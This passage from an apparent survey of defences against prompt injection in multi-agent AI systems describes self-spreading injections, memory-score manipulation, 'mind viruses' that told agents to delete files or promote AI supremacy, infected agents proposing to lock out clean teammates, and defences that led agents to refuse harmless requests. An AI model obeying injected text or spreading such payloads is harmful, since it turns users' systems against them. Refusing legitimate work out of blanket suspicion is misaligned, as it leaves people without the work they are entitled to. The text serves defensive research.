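The text also had to survive in each agent's memory. Before speaking, an agent retrieved the three memories with the best combined scores for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10, and its ratings of the infection text normally averaged 1.94 with GPT-4o and 1.00 with GPT-3.5. When the researchers added a sentence asking the model for the highest score, the averages rose to 10.00 and 9.84. Retrieving a memory also renewed its recency score, which made the agent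 more likely to retrieve it again. Without the added sentence, the infection died out after three turns.

This suggests that a defence does not have to block every transmission. In the equation above, lowering *r* only delays every agent becoming infected. But if agents also forget the text at a rate *f*, the infection dies out once *r* falls below *f*. A developer could therefore protect the memory as well as the messages, for example by not letting a model that reads untrusted text set the importance score. Ordinary software calculated the other two scores, so an attacker could not raise them just by putting instructions in the text.

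### Putting the sender's name on each message

In sender tagging, which Lee and Tiwari call LLM Tagging, software puts an agent's name in front of its reply before passing the reply to the next agent. The tag marks the reply as coming from another agent rather than the user. Lee and Tiwari admit that the idea may seem obvious, but they knew of no earlier work that had justified it.

Prompt Infection tested tagging alone and with each of the five borrowed defences. The table describes how each defence works between agents and gives the attack success rate with tagging added.

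| Borrowed defence | Change to the messages | Attack success with tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's | 0% |
| Instruction defence | Adds an instruction never to modify the user's instructions | 3% |
| Sandwiching | Puts the user's instructions around the previous agent's reply | 16% |
| Delimiting | Wraps text that comes from neither the system nor the user | At least 16% |
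| Random sequence enclosure | Wraps the user's prompt in a random string of characters | At least 16% |

Tagging alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Lee and Tiwari were not surprised, since a model can follow an injection in an email even when the prompt labels the text as an email. Marking alone stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after they put another character between the injection's words, which cancelled the effect of the marking symbol. They still considered marking the most promising defence when used alone. Delimiting and sandwiching let through nearly every attack.

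### Why the combinations might work

No attacks succeeded when tagging and marking were used together. If each had independently stopped a fixed share of attacks, about 72% (0.95 × 0.76) would still have succeeded. The two defences therefore seem to reinforce each other, though Lee and Tiwari did not test how.

The tag may identify the text, while the other defence gives the model a reason to treat it differently. A model told never to modify the user's instructions must first be able to identify which instructions are the user's. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) offers some support from experiments on how much weight a model gives a partner's judgement. In a pilot study, stating credentials and expertise had little effect, and the difference could easily have been chance (a 6% asymmetry, *p* = 0.23). Telling a model outright that it was the junior trainee and should give the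 senior expert's judgement significant weight worked better. These experiments concerned deference and not injection, but they suggest that a label needs a rule about how to use it.

Marking may also help because it repeats a symbol throughout the message, which keeps the boundary visible. A tag appears only once, at the start, and the model can lose track of it in a long text. The repeated symbol may also make the text harder to copy exactly, and the infection has to be copied exactly to spread.

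The 0% result is the least reliable of the three. Marking alone also scored 0% until the researchers wrote an attack against it, and they report no attack designed to defeat marking and tagging together. They wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated prompts can get past defences of this kind. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues later broke nearly every scenario protected by sandwiching or by spotlighting, the family of defences that includes marking. That study did not add sender tags, so it does not show that the combinations fail, but it makes the 0% unlikely to last.

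Other gaps make the result hard to apply. Lee and Tiwari ran full tests only on OpenAI's models, though preliminary tests on Claude found similar weaknesses. They also did not report how well the agents performed their ordinary tasks with the defences in place, which matters because a system whose agents ignored one another completely would also score 0%.

### What a tag leaves undone

To the receiving model, a tag is a few more words of input, which it can ignore. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking largely from style, so a message tagged as an agent's may still be given a user's authority if it reads like one from a user. Lee and Tiwari's infection text exploits this by posing as a new request from the user.

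An attacker can also imitate the tag. If the injected text contains a line in the same format, the receiver may attribute everything after it to another agent, perhaps the orchestrator. Software can delete such lines before adding the real tag, but it would also have to catch near copies, because a model may accept a tag with different brackets or spelling. A tag that includes a random sequence is harder to forge, because the attacker cannot guess the sequence when planting the text. If the system reused the sequence, however, an infected agent could copy it. Cryptographic signatures can prove which agent sent a message, but the receiver could still obey a signed message that is harmful.

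Even an accurate tag may not help much. In the contract example, it would correctly identify the reader as the sender of the summary, but tracing the false condition to the contract would require a record of where each claim came from.

### Developers' rules on the authority of other agents

Model developers can store the label outside the message text. Each message to an OpenAI model has a separate field for its role, which the application sets and the model cannot write. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a message's authority depends on this field. OpenAI's instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. The model's earlier messages, the output of tools, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

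The October 2025 version has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and none is meant for another agent. A developer has to send an agent's message under one of the five, and this choice decides how much authority the message has. A report sent as a tool result has no authority. The same report sent as an ordinary user message has a user's authority, unless the developer marks the text as untrusted. This mistake is easy to make because OpenAI describes the user role as both a catch-all for data and the place for users' requests.

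Delegation creates a further difficulty because a model could reasonably read it as a grant of authority. In their peer experiment, Lupinacci and colleagues told the second agent in its system prompt that other agents would call on it to complete operations. A model that took this as giving those agents authority could run the command without breaking the rules. OpenAI sets limits that might help. A model that delegates work must keep its subagents within the scope the user agreed to, and it should ask for confirmation before a consequential action if it is unclear where an instruction came from.

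Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) bases a sender's authority on its role in the conversation, whether it is a person or a model. When Claude directs subagents, it has the authority of an operator (the business that deploys the model) or a user over them. It should treat their replies only as information, even when they contain instructions. Claude need not follow instructions from an agent that works for somebody else, such as the other side in a negotiation, and may treat that agent with suspicion if it turns hostile.

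A deceived orchestrator can still give harmful orders under these rules. Anthropic limits the damage by asking Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt when their instructions could do more harm. A subagent might therefore question an order to disable a security system, but an order to email a price list would look routine.

Lee and Tiwari's infection would stop at the first agent if every model followed such rules perfectly, because instructions in a document have no authority by default. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its models do. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes rules it wants its models to meet within three months, and that training can lag behind, teach the wrong behaviour by accident or miss unusual situations. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and expects to write more detailed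 guidance for systems with several models.

### Training models to respect roles

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) partly tests whether a model that has learned to rank two roles can also rank a third. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on conflicts between system and user messages. They then tested it on cases from the IHEval benchmark that also involved tool messages, a role that did not appear in the training data.

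| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct when instructions agree | Correct when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 72.22% | 4.39% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.03% | 26.60% |
| Reasoning, with the ranking explained in the prompt | 83.04% | 33.25% |
| After training | 84.20% | 38.66% |

Explaining the ranking in the prompt added 6.65 percentage points on the conflicting cases, slightly more than the 5.41 that training added afterwards. Training did not reduce the score on cases without a conflict. But the trained model still got more than 60% of the conflicts wrong, even though no attacker was revising the instructions until they worked. The model is small, so larger ones may do much better.

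Researchers can also put the ranking into the training examples. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) adds a record of which role outranks which, and gives more weight to examples with conflicting instructions. In one example, the system prompt instructs the model only to identify the language of the user's text, which contains a request for a summary. Multi-agent training could use similar examples in which one agent's report contains a request to another agent.

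A system with an orchestrator, its subagents, their tools and several outside companies' agents could easily need more levels of privilege than current models have learned. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five levels because developers fix the role labels during training, and that it is unclear whether models can generalise to many more.

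Adding ranks would not be enough if no single ranking fits the agents. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives each message *m* a privilege level ℓ(*m*) from a totally ordered set, so any two messages either have equal rank or one outranks the other. Indirect prompt injection then occurs when the model mistakes low-privilege data for an instruction and lets it compete with a higher-ranking one. A single ranking works well for a developer, a user and a web page, but less well for a payments agent and a calendar agent, because the first should decide whether money may leave the account and the second whether a date is free. A rule for such agents would have to depend on the requested action as well as the sender.

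## Warning every agent: safety instructions and planted memories in a simulated laboratory

A sender tag identifies the agent that wrote a message, but the receiving model still has to decide whether to act on it. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to improve that decision by warning every agent with either an instruction or a false memory of having handled an attack well. The warnings reduced sabotage in a simulated laboratory, but some also made agents refuse harmless requests.

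### The laboratory and the attack

The simulation followed an earlier design for an AI-run chemistry laboratory. Seven agents with different roles worked together to find the best conditions for making certain porous crystals. An agent called Atlas managed the project, a job that a human does in the original design. Another, Deng, was the robot engineer.

Each agent processed its incoming messages in order of arrival. For each message, it reasoned and criticised its own plan in private notes, then chose its actions. It could write to other agents or run code. The agents ran in parallel, so one could deal with an attack while the others did ordinary work.

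Each run began when the researchers sent the research task to Atlas. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to a randomly chosen agent other than Atlas or Deng. They excluded Atlas because of its authority, and Deng because it would probably have obeyed at once without spreading the instruction. The attacker's goal was to sabotage the laboratory, and the attack succeeded if an agent ran code that made the robot do so.

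In one undefended run, the malicious instruction went to Faraday, which presented it to Curie as an urgent job for a client. Curie told Atlas that it was redirecting all resources to the job. Atlas then ordered Deng to prepare the robot and to follow the safety protocols "as confirmed with Faraday". Deng ran the code. Unlike in Lee and Tiwari's chains, no agent had copied the original text, and the last message before the sabotage looked like a careful order from the manager.

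### Four warnings

The researchers tested four defences and applied each one to all seven agents:

- **Passive instructions** in the system prompt told the agent to beware of suspicious messages.
- **Active instructions** also told it to work against the spread of malicious ones.
- **Passive vaccines** were false memories in which the agent had received a malicious message and refused it.
- **Active vaccines** were false memories in which it had refused and also messaged other agents to counter the attack.

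A vaccine was a worked example planted as the first entry in the agent's memory. None of the defences mentioned the sabotage. One vaccine, for instance, described a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

The researchers ran each of 12 malicious prompts three times for every combination of model and defence, making 36 simulations per combination and 900 in all. The table shows robustness, the share of simulations that did not end in sabotage.

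| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccines | Active vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 94.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 80.6% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 77.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 86.1% |
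| Average | 76.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 83.3% | 90.0% |

Peigné and colleagues recommend active vaccines as the most reliable defence, but active vaccines led active instructions by only four runs out of 180, which could easily be chance. Their larger lead over passive vaccines comes entirely from GPT-4o mini and the May version of GPT-4o, and passive vaccines did better on the other three models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo became less robust with either kind of instruction. With active instructions, sabotage occurred in 12 of its 36 runs, compared with five without any defence. Some of this increase may be chance, but the attacks could also have exploited the instruction. At least one was presented as an emergency warning, and an agent told to act against threats may act against a false one.

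Another weakness of the robustness score is that runs counted as robust if they ended because all the agents stopped writing to one another or reached a message limit. A defence that brought the laboratory to a halt would therefore have scored well.

### Harmless requests that agents refused

The researchers ran a second experiment to find out whether the defences made agents less helpful. They took 30 agents, each with a history of seven messages, from undefended simulations and tested each one on six unusual but harmless instructions. They did this with no defence, with each of the four defences and, according to their description, on six models, which makes 5,400 trials. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had complied.

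| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccines | Active vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.7% | 80.0% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 97.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 91.7% | 26.1% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
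| Published average | 87.1% | 52.3% | 60.7% | 87.5% | 87.6% |

The published averages differ slightly from the means of the five rows, perhaps because they include the sixth model.

Both kinds of instruction reduced cooperation on every model listed. The clearest case is the August version of GPT-4o, which prevented every act of sabotage when given active instructions but accepted only one unusual request in six. The first experiment alone would not have shown this loss of cooperation.

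Agents in a team often receive requests without knowing the reasons for them. A manager might ask an agent to repeat a measurement in reverse order because another agent suspects a fault in the instrument. If the measuring agent doesn't know about the suspected fault, the request looks odd, and a general warning about suspicious messages gives it grounds to refuse. The team may then miss the fault. Dividing work between specialists makes such refusals more likely, because each specialist knows less about the purpose of the whole task.

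The defence can cause refusals at any time, but it helps only during an attack. For the August GPT-4o, passive instructions prevented sabotage in an extra 19.4% of attacked runs and caused agents to refuse an extra 65.6% of unusual requests. Suppose that an attacker targets one run in 1,000 and that every run contains one unusual request. The defence would then be worthwhile only if an act of sabotage did about 3,400 times as much harm as a refusal. That may be true in a laboratory full of expensive equipment, but it is unlikely for agents that book meeting rooms.

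### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* gave the field a name for this problem. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term for the general loss of efficiency and performance that comes with stronger controls on coordination. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes "fundamental tradeoffs between security, performance, and coordination" in its definition of the field.

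Instructions improved security but reduced cooperation on only four of the five models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they made both worse. Active vaccines improved robustness on the other four models while changing the acceptance rate by less than two percentage points. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they raised the acceptance rate by about four points but did not improve robustness. Agents were more cooperative with active instructions than with passive ones on every model except the August GPT-4o.

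An example may interfere less with agents' legitimate work than an instruction does, because it shows the model what an attack looks like. An agent that remembers refusing to send away a microscope can compare a new request with that memory, whereas an agent told to beware of suspicious messages has to decide for itself what counts as suspicious.

But the second experiment may have understated the vaccines' drawbacks. The researchers added each defence to a history that the agent had built up without it, assuming for simplicity that this made no difference. In the first experiment, the attack came so early that the vaccine was almost the only thing in an agent's memory. In the second, the agent also had seven real messages in memory, which may have weakened the vaccine's influence. If so, its protection would probably also fade as an agent works for longer.

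Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting an odd request is also only a rough measure of collaboration. They suggest measuring outcomes for the whole system instead, such as whether the laboratory finds good conditions for its crystals.

### Mind viruses in newer models

The laboratory ran on OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers used only simple attacks. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a related threat on newer models from several developers in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it persuade others to do the same. They wrote the first versions with help from language models, then repeatedly kept those that spread best and had the model Kimi K2.5 revise them.

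Their first setting was a team of six coding agents that shared files and could message one another. The researchers infected one agent with an idea through its system prompt and allowed it only to send messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. After 30 turns, a language model judged each agent by its memory file, counting it as infected only if the file clearly promoted the idea.

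The AI-supremacy virus spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it. A virus that promoted the welfare of AI systems spread on all six models except DeepSeek V3.2, which did not record it in memory. Both viruses spread less when the infected agent could reach the team only through one other agent.

The second setting was a chain of brief meetings. An infected agent met a clean one, each had ten turns, and the system then wiped their conversation, so the virus could survive only in files. One file held the agent's standing instructions, which the agent could edit and the software inserted into its system prompt. Here the researchers tested viruses that told agents to advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly alter how the computer saves code, delete a user's files, or install a program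 from an unknown source.

All four viruses spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first infected agent passed its virus on in 61% of meetings. Of the agents infected later, 88% stored the virus in their standing instructions and passed it on in 55% of meetings. The other 12% stored it elsewhere and passed it on in 17%, mostly because they did not try to. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would remove much of the danger, and ordinary software can enforce that without relying on a model's judgement.

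A model that was immune in one setting was not always immune in the other. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5. Haiku never spread a harmful ideology in the chain, but it would delete files when the virus's text described this as routine cleaning of a shared computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune even then. The first infected Sonnet agent removed the virus from its own instructions and warned the agent it met.

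These viruses were also hard to make, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present threat limited. They searched about 700,000 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 that seemed designed to spread in this way. A few accounts had written most of the posts in each apparent outbreak. When those accounts stopped posting, other agents soon reposted much less.

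### One paragraph of warning

The researchers then added a short paragraph to the clean agents' standing instructions. It said that some agents carried ideas that try to spread themselves, asked the agent to help stop those ideas, and told it to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. The researchers had not refined the wording, but none of the four action viruses spread among agents with this paragraph.

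They also tried to evolve viruses that would defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no virus had spread beyond the first agent it reached. The best one, which was vaguer about passing itself on, infected that first agent about 5% of the time.

The warning worked much better than Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks would suggest for a defence of a few sentences in a prompt. One reason may be that a mind virus depends on a request to be copied. If the request is explicit, it matches the warning's description exactly, and if it is only implied, the next agent tends not to pass the virus on. An ordinary injection doesn't need to be copied. The attack in the contract example took a single email and worked whether or not any agent repeated the text, so this warning would not have covered it.

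The search was also fairly weak. Kimi K2.5 devised the new versions without being given known jailbreaks, and Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a virus built on a jailbreak might get a model to ignore the warning. They expect that defenders could respond by slightly rewording the warning, which is plausible but untested.

The test counted infections but did not measure how many legitimate requests a warned agent would refuse. The warning paragraph is more specific than Peigné and colleagues' instructions, so it may cause fewer such refusals. But teams sometimes need an agent to act on an instruction and pass it on, for example when an orchestrator asks a coding agent to switch to a new version of a library and tell the others to do the same. Repeating the harmless-request experiment with tasks like this would show whether warned agents still cooperate.

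### When agents warn one another

An active defence also uses the channel that carries the attack, the messages between agents. If one agent recognises a malicious message, its warning can reach others before the attacker does, so the agents need not all be equally good at detecting attacks. In one run with active vaccines, the attack compromised Edison, which told Atlas about a supposed emergency and demanded immediate action. Atlas did not comply and alerted Bohr, which alerted others, and the laboratory survived.

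The alerts were less helpful than this outcome suggests. The harmful order was no longer spreading, but the alerts repeated the false claim that the attacker had used to justify it, that somebody had taken over the facility. They also told the recipients to wait for further instructions. One alert went to Edison, the compromised agent.

Warnings can also reverse an infection. In the chain experiments, agents with the warning paragraph often persuaded infected agents to rewrite their standing instructions. In the simulated town's model of spread, this has the same effect as making agents forget the infecting text faster. One cured agent wrote itself new rules, including to consult other agents when unsure and to "prefer skepticism over efficiency". The next attacker could exploit the first rule through the agents it consults, and the second is the kind of general suspicion that made agents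 in the laboratory refuse harmless work.

An attacker can send warnings too. In the coding teams, infected Gemini 3 Flash agents commonly discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined them. One told another that a clean agent was now officially hostile and that they should lock it out of the shared code. Another treated a teammate's silence as disobedience and proposed that everyone ignore or overwrite its messages. If agents act on any warning about a peer, an attacker can use false warnings to isolate the agents that resist. Even a false warning that isolates nobody can stop work while the team investigates, as a false alarm from a classifier can.

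Developers could limit the damage by treating a warning as a reason to check, never as an order. The warning could give the suspicious message's log number, so that monitoring software or a person can examine the original without sending its text to the team again. Meanwhile, the system could hold back only the disputed action, such as running the robot, and let the accused agent continue its other work. This requires a log that the agents cannot alter and somebody with the authority to settle the dispute, both of which a company that runs all seven agents can provide.

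## Filters and signatures at every agent boundary: a six-agent financial pipeline

A warning in the prompt still leaves each agent to judge the messages it receives. A boundary filter is separate software that checks a message before the agent reads it, so it can protect an agent that would have believed the message. Researchers first put such filters between a single agent and its tools. A later experiment used them at every boundary in a team of six agents, along with signatures, tool restrictions and a monitor.

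### The filter between one agent and its tools

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters, each a language model with a short fixed prompt. The Minimizer removes details that the tool doesn't need before the agent's message reaches it. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and the tool's output, removes any instruction unrelated to the request, and passes on the rest of the output in the same format. It can therefore delete an injected sentence and keep the hotel rating above it, whereas a guard classifier only labels the text.

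The table shows results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL, so its row repeats published figures.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks, no attack | Ordinary tasks, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 41.7% | 71.7% | 55.6% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
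| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both filters | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack and left the agent more useful under attack than any other defence in the table. When there was no attack, it lowered the agent's score from 83% to 74%, or to 68% according to an appendix. The Minimizer added nothing to the Sanitizer's security here and sometimes damaged the task. In one travel task, it replaced the names of four hotels with those of famous hotels it treated as highly rated, such as the Ritz Paris.

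Bhagwatkar and colleagues report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of injections and never flagged clean text, but their appendix includes two examples in which it did flag clean text. In one, it deleted a bank account number because the number did not match the landlord's account in the user's request. The prompts in these examples differ from the published prompt, so the examples may come from an earlier version.

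### Weak benchmarks and a stronger attack

The Sanitizer also reduced attack success from 56% to 0% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy, and found faults in three of them.

In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. In another task, the agent fails if the recipient gets more than one message, even when one of them is correct. After the researchers fixed such faults, undefended GPT-4o's score on ordinary tasks under attack rose from 61% to 72%. InjecAgent does not measure usefulness.

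Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's plan whether or not the agent chose them, then counts their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success on undefended GPT-4o fell from about 68% to 9%. On Llama 3.3 70B it fell only from 63% to 53%, so this flaw in the benchmark does not explain the high rates on every model.

The researchers then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only where the last had failed. The first stage used a standard attack, and the second used seven templates that disguise an injection as routine, trusted information. In the third, a language model revised the injection up to ten times using feedback from the defence. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% to 12.5% and then to 30%. Against PromptArmor, a rival defence that uses a language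 model to find and remove injections, it rose from 8% in the first stage to 75.5% by the end.

Rewriting caused some of the Sanitizer's failures. In one case, it deleted an obvious decoy but kept the real injection, which carried a label that marked the user as verified. In another, it translated a Braille injection into plain English and passed it to the agent.

Using the Sanitizer between agents would also be slow, because every check is another call to a language model. GPT-4o took 511 seconds to complete AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without the Sanitizer and 1,697 seconds with it. Under attack, however, the Sanitizer was about 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL on the two sets of tasks that the researchers compared.

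The Sanitizer also needs a trusted request to compare the text with. Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume that the user's request is trustworthy, but an inner agent gets its task from the orchestrator. If the Sanitizer compared the text with the orchestrator's order, it would approve the email in the contract example, because the misled orchestrator ordered that email. Using the employee's original request would be safer, but legitimate subtasks, such as converting a currency, can also look unrelated to it.

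### Fourteen attacks on six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built on this work in a system for analysing financial documents. An orchestrator divided tasks among a retrieval agent that read company filings, a code agent that ran calculations, an analysis agent, a compliance agent that checked results against regulations, and an output agent. The attacker did not control any of the agents but could plant text that at least one of them would process. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

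The researchers defined 14 types of attack in four categories. The rates below are for agents whose only defence was protective instructions in their system prompts.

| Category | Types | Example | Success rate by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | The user's input redefines the task partway through | 16–22% |
| Tool output | 4 | A retrieved document contains an instruction | 38–48% |
| Inter-agent | 4 | A compromised agent puts an instruction in its reply | 26–36% |
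| Cascading | 3 | The orchestrator is tricked into sending work to the wrong agent | 24–32% |

Paul and Nandy prepared 50 payloads for each type of attack. They wrote the first ones by hand, varied the names and formatting, and revised those that failed against the agents' system prompts. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each type. The 31.2% average combines these highest rates, so the average for any single model may have been lower.

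They also report that four of the six agents (67%) acted outside their role at least once. Twelve of the attack types had specific targets among the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents, while the other two could target any agent. The 67% may therefore partly reflect which agents the researchers chose to target.

### Four defences and their results

The boundary filter compares each message's structure with the expected format (schema), runs a small guard classifier on the message, and enforces a maximum length. The length limit is meant to stop an agent from sending so much text that the receiver loses its system prompt.

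Message signing adds a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The signature is a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and a receiver can use the matching public key to check who signed the message and whether anyone has changed it. The record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task that produced it and the agents that contributed earlier. Receivers set aside unsigned messages.

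Role-limited tool access gives each agent credentials only for the tools its role requires. The communication monitor compares the flow of messages with the expected pattern. Other researchers have developed this approach much further.

Paul and Nandy tested each defence alone and then all four together. The last column averages the four rates, weighted by the number of attack types in each category. Paul and Nandy do not report this average.

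| Defence | Direct | Tool output | Inter-agent | Cascading | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary filter | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Communication monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

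The weighting reproduces the published starting average of 31.2%, but it gives 3.2% for the combined defences, where Paul and Nandy report 4.2%. They describe the remaining successes as direct and indirect injections, and 4.2% is the simple average of the direct and tool-output rates. They may have left out the other two categories by mistake. If so, correcting the average would make the defences look slightly better.

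More seriously, many of the rates could not have come from the experiment as described. With 50 payloads per type, each type's success rate must be a multiple of two percentage points, as all the starting rates are. The average of four such rates must be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which rules out 2.8%, 1.2% and 4.6%. Similar arithmetic rules out all the fractional rates for direct and cascading attacks. Paul and Nandy may have run more attempts with the defences on, or averaged the results differently, but they describe neither. The table is a better guide to which defences helped most than to exact rates.

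### Why did the filter not reduce inter-agent injection?

The filter was the best single defence overall, but inter-agent injection stayed at 31%. This is odd, because Paul and Nandy write that every message entering or leaving an agent passes through the filter, and their conference slides list messages between agents among the texts it covers.

The length limit alone should have helped, because one of the four inter-agent attacks relies on long messages. That attack succeeded 28% of the time without the filter. If the limit had halved that rate, the average for all four would have fallen to 27.5%.

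The researchers may have run the filter only on user input and tool output in this test, and copied the starting rate into the inter-agent column. Other entries also match the starting rates exactly, such as 19% for direct injection with signing, although signing would not be expected to affect direct injection. Alternatively, the classifier may have recognised instructions in documents but not in the ordinary style of an agent's reply, though that would not explain why the length limit had no effect.

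Whatever the cause, the result is no evidence that the filter works on agents' own messages, and checking those messages was the main reason for adding it inside the system. Most of its measured benefit came from checking text from outside the system, as the Sanitizer does.

### A valid signature on a poisoned message

Signing reduced inter-agent injection from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to forge one, because the software signs its poisoned message with the agent's real key, as it does any other message.

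*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for securing a chain of agent components, assumes that an attacker cannot forge a signature but may get a compromised component to sign an invalid message with its own key. A separate verifier must therefore accept the complete set of records before any action takes effect.

The 2.8% is also hard to reconcile with Paul and Nandy's account of signing. They claim signing stops three of the four inter-agent attacks and do not mention the fourth, which uses long messages. If signing had stopped those three completely and left the fourth at 28%, the average would have been 7%.

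Something other than the signature must have blocked many of these attacks, unless the test messages were forged. The researchers may have inserted poisoned messages into the channel from outside, and the receivers would then have rejected them for lacking a signature. Such a test wouldn't show whether the system is protected against a hijacked agent, only whether it is protected against a forger.

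Alternatively, the provenance check may have rejected messages because of where their contents came from. A receiver could refuse any instruction that traces back to a document, or any request for work from an agent outside the planned chain. Such rules could stop a hijacked agent, but a broad version would also block normal work, because the retrieval agent's job is to report what documents contain. Paul and Nandy do not describe the rule or report how many ordinary tasks the system completed under it.

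A narrower rule would depend on how an agent uses the content. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action to result from an authenticated user's instruction, and data to enter a tool call only from permitted sources. Either requirement would stop the second email in the contract example. The design also requires the agent's reasoning to follow the user's aims. A record of sources does much less to enforce this, because a document can mislead an agent without giving any instruction.

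### What signing adds when an agent has been misled

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, separated the effect of signing from that of other checks. In their invented office tasks, such as approving payments, an orchestrator read a request and listed its requirements, each with an exact quotation from the request and a condition that software could test. Two workers then proposed values for different settings, and a merger agent made the final decision.

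In two versions of the system, software tested the final decision against this list, allowed one repair attempt, and refused to proceed if the decision still failed. One of these versions also signed the list. A third version used an ordinary structured list and did not check the decision. The table shows the share of runs in which a system using Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that broke at least one requirement.

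| Attack | Structured list, no check | Unsigned list, decision checked | Signed list, decision checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Requirement changed between agents | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False revision in a worker's tool result | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |

When an attacker changed an unsigned list on its way between agents, the software tested the decision against the forged requirement and approved it. Signing the list let the system detect the change, but it then refused to act in nearly every run and completed none of the tasks, so an attacker who could not cause a harmful decision could still stop the work.

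Signing made no difference when a worker read a false tool result, the case that more closely resembles a hijacked agent. All of the improvement over the structured list came from checking the decision, and most of it also appeared without an attack. On this evidence, a signature alone would not have produced Paul and Nandy's reduction.

Chen and colleagues then placed one malicious line where it could affect the orchestrator before the software signed the list. The share of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5% on Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% on gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% on gemma-4-12b. All 129 lists from these attacks had valid signatures.

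The system already had a simple provenance check, which dropped any item whose quotation did not appear word for word in the request. This check could miss an item that combined a genuine quotation with the wrong condition, or a list that omitted a requirement. Chen and colleagues designed a stricter gate that also looked for missing requirements. In a replay of the recorded runs, it blocked every harmful decision caused by the malicious line. But it also refused 45.8% of harmless requests on Qwen3-8B, 11.1% on gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% on gemma-4-12b.

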